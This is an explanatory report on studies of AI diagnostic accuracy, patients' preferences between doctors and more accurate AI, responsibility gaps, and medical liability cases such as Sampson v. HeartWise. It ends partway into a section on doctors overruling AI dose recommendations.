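# Why people want an accountable human in medicine, education and care, even when AI is more accurate

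## Accuracy, accountability and what people are asking for

Doctors, teachers, social workers and therapists now use software to help them make judgments. Programs suggest diagnoses, mark essays, score the risk that a child will come to harm at home, and recommend that an insurer refuse a treatment. On a growing number of these tasks, the software is right more often than the professional. Patients, families, courts, legislatures and professional bodies still ask for a human who is accountable for the decision. Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports that nearly one in five US physicians were already using AI to help with diagnosis by spring 2026, and that British doctors worried most about AI errors and liability.

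A patient came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with a blood clot in the lungs, improved, and then got worse. The doctors thought the blood thinners were failing. Researchers gave the patient's records to o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024, and its output pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can cause inflammation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that the model was correct. The test did not affect anyone's treatment. But suppose a hospital uses such a model live, a doctor follows it, and lupus turns out to be the wrong answer. The family will want to know who changed the treatment and why, and it is not obvious whom they should ask. Medical Brief quoted Adam Rodman, a physician who helped lead the study, as saying, "There is not a formal framework right now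 for accountability."

This case mixes the question of whether the doctor or the machine is right more often with the question of who is accountable when a decision is wrong. Experiments can settle the first, but no accuracy figure settles the second, because a system that is right 95% of the time still gets one patient in twenty wrong.

### How accurate AI is in care

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1 with two senior physicians on the records of 76 real emergency patients, including the lupus patient. The model and the physicians each wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, at three points: triage, the first meeting with an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who or what had written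 them, and mostly could not guess. The table gives the share of cases in which the list included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right for 51 patients and the two physicians for 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. The model and the physicians worked from text alone, without seeing how distressed or gray a patient looked. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that this was a second opinion from a file, not a live decision about a patient. However, the model, o1, is now two years old, and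 Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues expected newer models to do at least as well.

The gap between AI and doctors is much wider on written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, turned 304 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters in which a doctor or the software chooses which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts working through the case together, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). In the version of the study that *Science* published in October 2026, it reached the right diagnosis in 83% of cases. General physicians working alone with reference materials did so in 36%, according to Сизов's *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний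 інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (2026), published on the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

That comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because cases this strange normally go to specialists or teams, and the researchers tested neither. In the 2025 version, the 21 physicians had no reference materials, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*, and the system was about four times as accurate. When the doctors have reference materials, it is a little over twice as accurate. The models also changed in the meantime, so the reference materials don't explain all of the narrowing, but some of the original gap surely came from the conditions the doctors worked under.

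A third comparison used real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, asked 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic to chat by text with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, up to five days before they saw a clinician. Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the patients' charts for the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included it in 90% of cases, and its top three did in 75%. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The two sides were not independent, because the clinicians had AMIE's transcript before the visit. The study also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints.

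The evidence on treatment is mixed. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues found that o1 scored 89% on five written cases about what to do next for a patient, against 34% for doctors with ordinary resources. But humans kept an edge in the AMIE clinic, and The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) also rated doctors as better at weighing treatment options. A plausible explanation is that a written case comes with a marking scheme, while a plan for a real patient has to fit what that patient can afford and will actually do.

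Better decisions do not necessarily make people healthier. In a randomized trial with more than 9,600 patients at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI support tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it offers little evidence about whether AI or clinicians are more accurate.

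Models also still fail in ways that would worry an emergency doctor. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) gave models real chest-pain cases step by step and found that a single test value tended to decide the diagnosis. After a negative troponin test, which checks the blood for signs of heart muscle damage, models ruled out the heart and never ordered the scan that could have revealed a torn aorta or a clot in the lungs. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found them consistently weakest at differential diagnosis, the skill on which o1 beat the Boston physicians. AI's lead is therefore real for diagnosis from text, at least against generalists and small groups of doctors, but much less certain for treatment and for what happens to patients afterwards.

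Simple statistical rules were matching or beating clinicians' judgment long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which reviewed about twenty studies comparing clinicians' judgment with such rules, such as a formula that adds up a few test scores to predict whether a patient will relapse. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in 2000 and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average; clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A 2006 meta-analysis of studies on mental health practitioners, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, found a 13% advantage for the rules in its most rigorous group of studies. Clinicians mostly continued to rely on their own judgment, and Meehl was still criticizing this in the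 1980s.

### What it means to answer for a decision

Accountability here means having to explain a decision, facing possible sanctions for it and having to help repair any harm. The duty to explain a decision to the person affected is called answerability. A surgeon who must explain to a family why she operated is answerable to them, whether or not anyone punishes her. Sanctions include a suspended license, a lost job, a ruined reputation and, rarely, prosecution. Repair is often money, but it can also be corrective treatment, an apology or a change to the procedure that went wrong.

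Liability is narrower than accountability. It is the legal duty to pay for harm. A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent professional would have done in the same position. The obvious way to sue the company behind a diagnostic program is through product liability, which makes companies liable for harm caused by their defective products.

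Explanation, sanction and repair usually all involve the same doctor, but one can happen without the others. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme pays patients for treatment injuries whether or not anyone was negligent, so a patient can receive repair without anyone being sanctioned. A licensing board can strike off a doctor while the patient receives nothing. Software separates the three further. A language model can give reasons on request, but they may not be the reasons that produced its output, and it has no license to lose. Its maker has money to compensate a patient but has never met the patient. People who consult a public chatbot on their own may not even get compensation. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London told the Science Media Centre that such a chatbot has no regulatory status and no liability when it is wrong.

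### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

*The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, gives the best-known account of how accountability can go missing. Matthias observed that with an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for how she uses it if it behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. This assumes that somebody can predict and control the machine's behavior. But when a machine learns from data, its behavior depends on what it has learned, and neither the programmer nor the operator can foresee it. It would be unfair to blame people for what they could neither predict nor prevent. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems no person can fairly be blamed, because a machine made the choice.

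Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while in use. Many medical models stay fixed after release, but their makers still cannot predict what a model will output for a given patient, so most of his argument still applies. A common reply is that somebody always chose to use the machine and can answer for that choice, even without having foreseen the mistake. How much this helps depends on whether patients can reach that person.

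The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had come to rely on automation had a few minutes to understand a confusing emergency. Much of the public blame went to the pilots. A hospital could produce the same result by asking a doctor to sign off hundreds of machine readings a day. Patients would have a named doctor to hold accountable, but they might be no safer.

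### Deciding, approving and monitoring

Whether having a human in the role protects anyone depends a good deal on what that person does. A doctor who decides treats the software's output as one piece of evidence and reaches her own conclusion. A doctor who approves receives a finished recommendation that takes effect only when she signs it. A doctor who monitors watches a system and steps in if something goes wrong. The system may be autonomous, meaning that its output takes effect without a person approving each case.

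In the AMIE study, people did two of these jobs. A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen, with instructions to interrupt if the patient seemed at risk of harming themselves or others, became seriously distressed by the chat, asked to stop, or was at risk of clinical harm. Afterwards the same physician corrected any errors with the patient. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues recorded no interruptions in 100 conversations. That is reassuring about gross failures, but 100 conversations are too few to learn much about rare ones. Another clinician then saw the patient at the appointment and decided on treatment.

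People can make mistakes by overriding a system's recommendation, meaning they decide differently, or by failing to override it. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output despite having evidence that should raise doubt. On the five treatment cases, doctors with access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41%, almost exactly what GPT-4 scored alone, while doctors without it scored 34%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the doctors with access might be deferring to the model unconsciously. The averages are consistent with that explanation, but also with doctors making sensible use of good advice. Data on what the doctors did when GPT-4 was wrong would help distinguish the two.

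Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. Oversight that exists on paper but has almost no chance of changing the outcome is ceremonial. Any of the three jobs can be meaningful or ceremonial. A physician who monitors an AI system and can stop it may protect patients better than one who nominally makes the decision, but does so in forty seconds with the machine's answer already on the screen.

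### Why people might want a human

People who ask for a human may want different things. Some want an explanation. A patient whom a program has ranked low for surgery wants to know why, in terms of her own case, and probably wants to argue. Software can give her the reasons, but arguing is only worthwhile if the listener can change the decision.

Others want someone to blame or to sue. A well-insured company can compensate them as well as a doctor can, and perhaps better, but its money will not satisfy those who want a person to face what happened.

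Another argument for accountability is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. Andrew Parsons and Rodman use it to argue that doctors must keep ownership of treatment decisions, in a commentary summarized in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Because the argument depends on how people behave, evidence could count against it. Fear of lawsuits can also push doctors to order tests that protect the doctor more than the patient.

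A family deciding whether to stop treatment may also want someone to sit with them and share the burden of the choice, and that person need not be the best diagnostician. The wish to be treated as an individual is related but separate. It comes partly from a worry that the program lacks some detail a doctor would have noticed, and partly from a desire for respect, which more data would not supply.

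Finally, people may doubt the accuracy figures, with reason. Faisal pointed out that an average from one Boston hospital is thin evidence about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. Xing noted that nobody had analyzed which patients the model got wrong. A patient who prefers a doctor because of such doubts is not necessarily mistaken.

Psychologists often call such preferences algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as accurate. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that people also use the term when nobody knows which is better, in which case the preference may not be a mistake. The causes they list include a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgment by machine, a belief that human experts know things algorithms do not, ignorance of why algorithms perform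 well, and a greater readiness to forgive people's errors than a machine's. The list does not include the wish for someone who will answer for an error, which a patient could still have while fully accepting that the machine is better.

An objection to AI is performance-based if it disappears once AI does the job well enough, and principle-based if it remains however well AI does the job. Doubt about the figures is performance-based, the wish for a person who can face blame looks principle-based, and the worry about individual treatment may be a mix of the two. Someone who says "I want a doctor" could have either kind of objection. An experimenter can begin to find out which by asking people to assume that the machine is more accurate and then choose between it and a human.

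## Patients choosing between a doctor and a more accurate machine

The term algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which studied predictions about students and air travel rather than patients' choices. Participants earned money for accurate predictions and chose whether to rely on a person or a statistical model. In three of the five studies, they played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, using details such as test scores and work experience. In the other two, they guessed where US states ranked for departing airline passengers. The model used the same information. Before choosing, some participants saw how well the model predicted, some saw how well a person did, some saw both and some saw neither.

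People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's for the students and 90% to 97% larger for the states. Yet participants who had seen the model's results, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Of those who saw both the model's and a person's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even they chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, although in one of the four studies that made this comparison the difference could have been due to chance. Seeing the person's mistakes, which were larger, did not make participants significantly less likely to bet on the person.

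Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to manage 17 themselves. The model actually averaged 6 and the participants 2. Both fell far short, but only the model consistently lost people's confidence. Before seeing it perform, people had more confidence in the model than in the human. Similarly, laypeople in the six experiments of *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm.

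Most participants in the 2015 studies were choosing between the model and their own predictions, so pride could explain some of the result. But the same pattern appeared when the alternative was the predictions of another participant, a stranger who would never have to explain a prediction and could not be punished for a bad one. People can therefore reject a machine that has made mistakes without wanting anyone to be accountable.

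The same team later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its output, even slightly. This suggests that some people want a say in the decision. Patients can usually get one by arguing with their doctor, but wanting a say is different from wanting the doctor to answer for the result.

### Sharing responsibility with a doctor

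Promberger and Baron (2006), in *Do patients trust computers?*, examined accountability more directly. Participants imagined having to decide whether to have an operation, given a recommendation from either a physician or a computer program. They were more likely to follow the physician's recommendation. They also said they would feel less responsible if they followed a recommendation than if they went against it, and this reduction was larger when the recommendation came from a physician. The difference statistically explained part of the preference for the physician.

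The result matters for accountability because it concerns who is responsible for the decision. A patient who regrets an operation she had on her surgeon's advice can ask the surgeon to explain and complain to the licensing board. If she followed a program's advice, she may not know whom to ask, and may conclude that the choice was hers alone. Promberger and Baron's participants seem to have expected to blame themselves, whereas in Matthias's responsibility gap there is nobody to blame.

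In a second study, participants had a stronger desire to decide for themselves when a computer gave the recommendation or made the decision. This desire was also stronger when they had to accept a decision than when they only received a recommendation. Patients may therefore object more strongly to a program if they cannot refuse its decision than if they can ignore its advice.

These results are limited as evidence about accountability. The participants also trusted the physician more to make a good recommendation, so the experiment did not separate responsibility from expected accuracy. Also, patients can feel relieved of responsibility even if the doctor is not accountable in practice. A patient who doesn't know that her doctor signs whatever the program recommends might feel just as relieved.

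### The worry about being an unusual case

Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge proposed a different explanation in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains eleven studies. They argued that people see themselves as unique and machines as treating every case the same way, so people worry that a machine will miss what is unusual about them. They called this worry uniqueness neglect. It resembles an old example of Meehl's, in which a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg will know to ignore it.

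The topics studied included stress, skin cancer, emergency triage and heart surgery. When the human and the AI performed equally well, people were less likely to use the AI, and they would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way round. The preference for a human disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when participants were choosing for somebody else, or when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. In a summary from NYU Stern, Bonezzi recommended "enlisting physicians to verify and endorse" what AI providers recommend.

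The result about AI that supports a doctor fits uniqueness neglect and a demand for accountability equally well. Adding the doctor gave patients someone who could notice unusual facts about them and whom they could also complain about or sue.

According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Longoni et al (2019)*, the team tested whether people preferred a human because they could offload responsibility onto one, and found that uniqueness neglect explained the preference better. This is in some tension with Promberger and Baron, although they found only a partial effect. Offloading is also only one part of accountability, since a patient could be willing to take responsibility for her choice and still want somebody held accountable if the machine gets it wrong.

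### What happens when the AI is better

Studies 3A to 3C gave participants a direct choice between a human and a more accurate AI for skin cancer screening, triage of a possible emergency and pacemaker implantation. Participants compared provider X, always a human, with provider Y, either another human or a computer. The researchers described Y as equally accurate, slightly more accurate or much more accurate. For the pacemaker, they gave complication rates. Participants rated their preference on a 7-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favored Y.

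The 2019 paper presented the results as evidence that people resisted medical AI even when it was better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) concluded the opposite from the same averages in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*. The table shows the average answers when Y was the computer. The numbers in brackets are the lower 95% confidence limits that Pezzo and Beckstead calculated.

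| Task | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker implant | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

All six averages and their lower limits are above 4, though the first lower limit is only just above it, so on average people preferred the AI once it was more accurate. Accuracy also had a larger effect than the type of provider. Pezzo and Beckstead measured both effects with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers that a factor accounts for after setting the other factors aside. It was 0.445 to 0.479 for accuracy and 0.131 to 0.222 for whether Y was a human or a computer.

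The original team read these numbers as resistance because they were comparing two groups. People preferred Y, the more accurate option, more strongly when it was a human than when it was an equally accurate computer. But they usually still preferred the computer to the less accurate alternative.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had meant this all along. In a compensatory decision, a strength on one feature can make up for a weakness on another, as when a tenant accepts a smaller flat because the rent is low. They wrote that they had never claimed in their earlier paper that people always reject medical AI, and that a large enough difference in performance could lead people to choose it.

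Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification and thought it was needed. In *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory* (2020), they wrote that they knew of more than 25 articles citing the 2019 paper, and that none mentioned that people resisted AI only when it was no more accurate than the human. A few cited it as showing the reverse. They added that other researchers had misread the 2015 forecasting studies in the same way, by leaving out that participants who had seen no results preferred the algorithm. *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?*, which the 2019 researchers wrote for Harvard Business Review, had encouraged the misreading by describing patients as reluctant to use medical AI "even when it outperforms human doctors".

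Pezzo and Beckstead are right that the average participant chose the more accurate AI, although being a machine still counted against it, as Longoni and colleagues argue. Longoni and colleagues' stronger claim, that people are less sensitive to a machine's performance than to a human's, has weaker support. Studies 3A to 3C showed no significant interaction between accuracy and provider type, meaning that extra accuracy helped the computer about as much as it helped the human, which looks more like a fixed penalty for being a machine.

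An average can also hide people who would never choose the machine. A score of 4.64 could mean that everyone mildly preferred the AI, or that a majority strongly preferred it and a minority refused it. Anyone who objected on principle would be in that minority, and the published averages do not show its size. Participants may also have doubted the accuracy figures, or doubted that the figures applied to them, and an experimenter cannot prevent this by telling them to accept the figures.

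### When people prefer AI

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argued that people's preferences depend on whether they think AI is more capable than humans at a task and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI when they saw it as more capable and personal treatment as unnecessary (d = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

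The most relevant cases for medicine are those in which people think AI is more capable but still want personal treatment. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports these cases separately, in an analysis that splits tasks at the median on each question.

| | Personalization less necessary | Personalization more necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

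When people wanted personal treatment, the perceived capability of the AI made almost no difference to their preference (−0.36 against −0.40, where a positive number means that people preferred AI). This suggests that greater accuracy alone will not overcome the preference for a human in such cases. But the comparison is between different tasks, and the need for personal treatment was not randomly assigned. In studies 3A to 3C, where the researchers varied accuracy within a single medical task, accuracy mattered a great deal.

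Results also varied widely between studies. For tasks in the top left cell, the researchers expected 80% of comparable new studies to find effects between −0.26 and 0.66, so some would find a preference for humans. The meta-analysis includes Dietvorst and colleagues, Promberger and Baron and the 2019 medical studies, so it doesn't independently confirm their findings. Its most recent articles are from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss their symptoms.

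The desire for personal treatment probably isn't just a desire for sympathy. When Qin and colleagues replaced the need for personalization with a rating of how much a task involved emotions, they could no longer predict when people would prefer AI.

People's preference for human advice also depends on whether they have to act on it. A separate meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, found that people who had to choose whether to follow advice generally preferred it from a human, while people who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommended, but they rated AI plans just as highly when they did not have to follow them. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

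A doctor's advice may not be better than an AI's, and people may not be able to tell when it is. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes a study in which 300 people rated medical advice without knowing who had written it. They found the AI's advice more trustworthy than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. So people who prefer a doctor's advice do not seem to prefer it for its wording.

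Given Promberger and Baron's results, one would expect this difference between bystanders and decision-makers. Someone who follows a treatment plan, rather than only rating it, has responsibility to share. But she also has more to lose if the plan is wrong, and might want a human because she thinks a human is safer. The meta-analysis does not separate these explanations.

### How much a clinician's presence is worth

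Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, measured how people weigh accuracy against having a clinician present. Their conjoint experiment asked people to choose between options whose features varied at random. For example, someone might choose between an excellent AI with no clinician and a mediocre AI with one. From thousands of such choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature affects what people pick, without asking them what matters to them.

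The 3,000 US adults in the study imagined going to a medical facility with a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth would photograph the rash, and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Each person chose between two such visits six times, for a total of 36,000 visits. All the visits cost the same. The table shows how much each feature of a visit changed the chance that people would choose it.

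| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician present | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative US data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
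| Approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | +11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | +11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 |

The figures in the paper and in the university's article, Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*, are percentage points, although both present them as percentages. The paper describes a clinician as making people "18.4% more likely" to choose a visit. Since people always chose one of two visits, the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. The chance was therefore roughly 59% with a clinician and roughly 41% without one, a relative increase of about 45%.

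Bracic and colleagues concluded that AI performance mattered most, which was true across the full range they tested. But the 32.5 points come from replacing an AI that is worse than a general practitioner with one that is better than a specialist, and few hospitals would knowingly use the worse one. Improving an AI from general practitioner level to above specialist level adds 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for a clinician. A hospital whose AI already matches a general practitioner could therefore attract more patients by putting a clinician in the room than by buying the best AI available.

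The range of options also helps explain why an earlier conjoint study ranked the factors differently. In study 4 of the 2019 paper, people chose among human and robotic providers with accuracy of 81%, 84% or 87% and prices from $20 to $60. Longoni and colleagues reported that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, much less than the difference between a poor general practitioner and a top specialist. The choice of provider was also starker, because people chose between a human and a machine, whereas every visit in the 2026 study involved AI.

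Neither study shows why people wanted the human. Bracic and colleagues told participants whether a clinician was present, but not whether the clinician would make the diagnosis, approve it or just be in the room. Participants could have imagined someone who would catch the AI's mistakes, answer questions, offer reassurance or take the blame. When the researchers asked people to explain their first choice, about 26% mentioned the AI's performance and 23% mentioned the clinician.

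A clinician's presence and an AI as good as a general practitioner had almost the same effect on which visit people chose, but the AI's performance increased their trust in the diagnosis more. People may therefore have wanted the clinician partly for reasons other than trust in the diagnosis. Those reasons might include accountability, but they might equally include company.

The participants were imagining a fairly harmless rash, and they knew exactly how good the AI was, which real patients rarely do. Real patients also cannot count on a clinician to check the AI's work. Nicholson Price, a law professor who co-wrote the study, warned that health systems should not assume that clinicians will have the time or skill to do this at every visit, or even be available.

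### Separating accountability from dignity and trust

Some people may want a human because a machine's decision feels degrading. *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 478 North American adults. Each read two or three short scenarios in which a health professional or an "AI healthcare app" diagnosed a condition or decided who would get a kidney or a ventilator. The outcome also varied. The researchers asked how respectfully participants felt treated, how dehumanizing the decision was, how much they trusted the decision-maker and whether it was appropriate for that person or app to decide.

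People found AI decision-makers more dehumanizing than human ones, whatever the decision. On a 5-point scale of dehumanization, a human who made a diagnosis scored 2.50, and an AI that made the same diagnosis scored 3.17. Even a human who refused someone a kidney or ventilator scored lower (3.01) than an AI that granted it (3.31). In that comparison, people were more satisfied with the AI's outcome because they got the treatment, but they still found the AI more dehumanizing.

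The results for respect were slightly different. For diagnosis, people felt that a human treated them more respectfully than an AI did. When kidneys or ventilators were being allocated, the difference was not statistically significant, and whether people got the resource mattered more. This counts against the idea that people always want a human most when the stakes are highest.

The experiment doesn't show whether dignity would still matter if people knew the AI was more accurate, because the scenarios gave no accuracy figures. People trusted the AI less, and those who reported less trust also tended to feel less respected. Some doubted that an app could diagnose a serious condition, while others objected to AI making the decision at all. "A real doctor should determine that, not an app," wrote one person whom the AI had refused a kidney or ventilator in the scenario.

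In participants' written comments, the theme closest to accountability was missing explanations, which made up about 2% of the coded comments. One participant demanded answerability, writing, "I want a human to explain." None of the themes concerned punishment or compensation. This is weak evidence that people don't care about them, since the questions were about fairness, dignity and respect, and nobody in the scenarios had suffered from a wrong decision. Formosa and colleagues cite a 2021 literature review by Bhandari and colleagues in which patients' concerns did include who would be liable and accountable if an AI misread a scan.

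None of these experiments varied whether anybody would have to explain a mistake, lose a license or pay for the harm. Promberger and Baron came closest by asking patients how responsible they themselves would feel. A conjoint experiment could test the effect of accountability directly by adding features to the visits Bracic and colleagues described. Some visits could come with guaranteed compensation for a wrong diagnosis, and some with a promise that a named doctor would meet the patient to explain it. Others could include a friendly clinician who had no responsibility for the diagnosis, to show how much of the 18.4 points comes from just having someone there.

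## Juries judging a doctor who overruled AI

A patient who sues a doctor clearly cares who is held responsible for mistakes, which saying she wants a doctor doesn't necessarily show. In the United States, lay jurors often decide whether the doctor must pay, so asking ordinary adults to judge an invented case can give researchers some idea of how courts might treat a doctor who overruled AI.

### How a patient proves negligence

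*Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* lists the four elements of negligence as duty, breach, causation and damages. Suppose a radiologist reports that a brain scan is clear when it shows bleeding. Duty is rarely disputed, because a doctor who reads a patient's scan owes her a duty of care. To prove breach, the patient has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of care. To prove causation, she has to show that the mistake led to her injury, so the claim fails if the bleeding would have caused the same injury anyway. To prove damages, she has to show that she suffered harm for which a court can award money.

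Breach is hard to judge because competent radiologists also miss things. Each side usually hires medical experts, who disagree about what a competent doctor would have done, and the jury decides whom to believe. According to Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), when software is involved, the patient also has to show that the doctor's decision to follow or reject its output was unreasonable.

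Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving software, some of them outside medicine. Patients have sued hospitals and software makers as well as doctors, but claims against makers often fail. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability to software, and the patient has to identify what was wrong with the software's design, not just show that the software was wrong. That is difficult when even experts cannot see how a model reached its output. A claim against a doctor is simpler because the doctor has a recognized duty to the patient and other doctors can testify about what they would have done.

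### A license that left decisions to the clinic

In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, for a heart check. His father had died of a congenital heart defect months earlier, and the family wanted to know whether anyone had inherited it. The staff ran a series of tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a company in Texas whose software labeled each result normal or abnormal. The software labeled his heart ultrasound normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner then told him he was healthy. He died less than three weeks later of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle.

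His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. A trial court dismissed all her claims without a trial, but the Alabama Supreme Court reversed part of that decision in May 2023 (*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.*, Justia).

The negligence claim against HeartWise failed. Its license agreement stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", and the court held that the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, making diagnoses and referring patients to specialists. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of its software's rules, but Alicia Sampson had not alleged an error in either and had no evidence of one. Her own cardiology expert testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties, and he blamed the clinic for using it on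 a man of 29. The court also noted that her complaints concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, and she had conceded that this statute did not apply to HeartWise.

Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* presents the license as the reason HeartWise owed no duty over diagnosis, and advises AI companies to describe their tools as aids to a doctor's judgment. The license clearly helped, but it was one of several reasons. A patient with evidence that the software's rules were wrong would have a stronger case than Alicia Sampson did. HeartWise still had to face her fraud claim, because there was evidence that its website had helped persuade her husband to go to the clinic.

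The clinic and its doctors had never asked the trial court to dismiss the negligence claims against them, so those claims survived. Mello and Guha write that the case could proceed because of the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the software. But the Supreme Court did not consider whether the doctors had been careless, so the ruling gives little guidance on how far a doctor may rely on software.

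These doctors had accepted the software's output. One of them read the electrocardiogram himself and reviewed the HeartWise report, but he testified that nobody interpreted the ultrasound film before Joshua Sampson died. The license gave the doctors the final decision, but hardly any human judgment went into the ultrasound result. They still had more control than the people in Elish's moral crumple zones, because they could have looked at the film or referred Sampson to a cardiologist.

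HeartWise's software was much simpler than a modern AI model. The case may still matter for AI, because Mello and Guha found that courts do not seem to distinguish between AI and older software.

### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

In 2019 the law professor Nicholson Price and two colleagues suggested that the law would push doctors toward standard care, even when AI recommended an unusual treatment. They argued that a doctor who followed such a recommendation would be taking a legal risk, which could discourage doctors from using AI to tailor treatment to individual patients.

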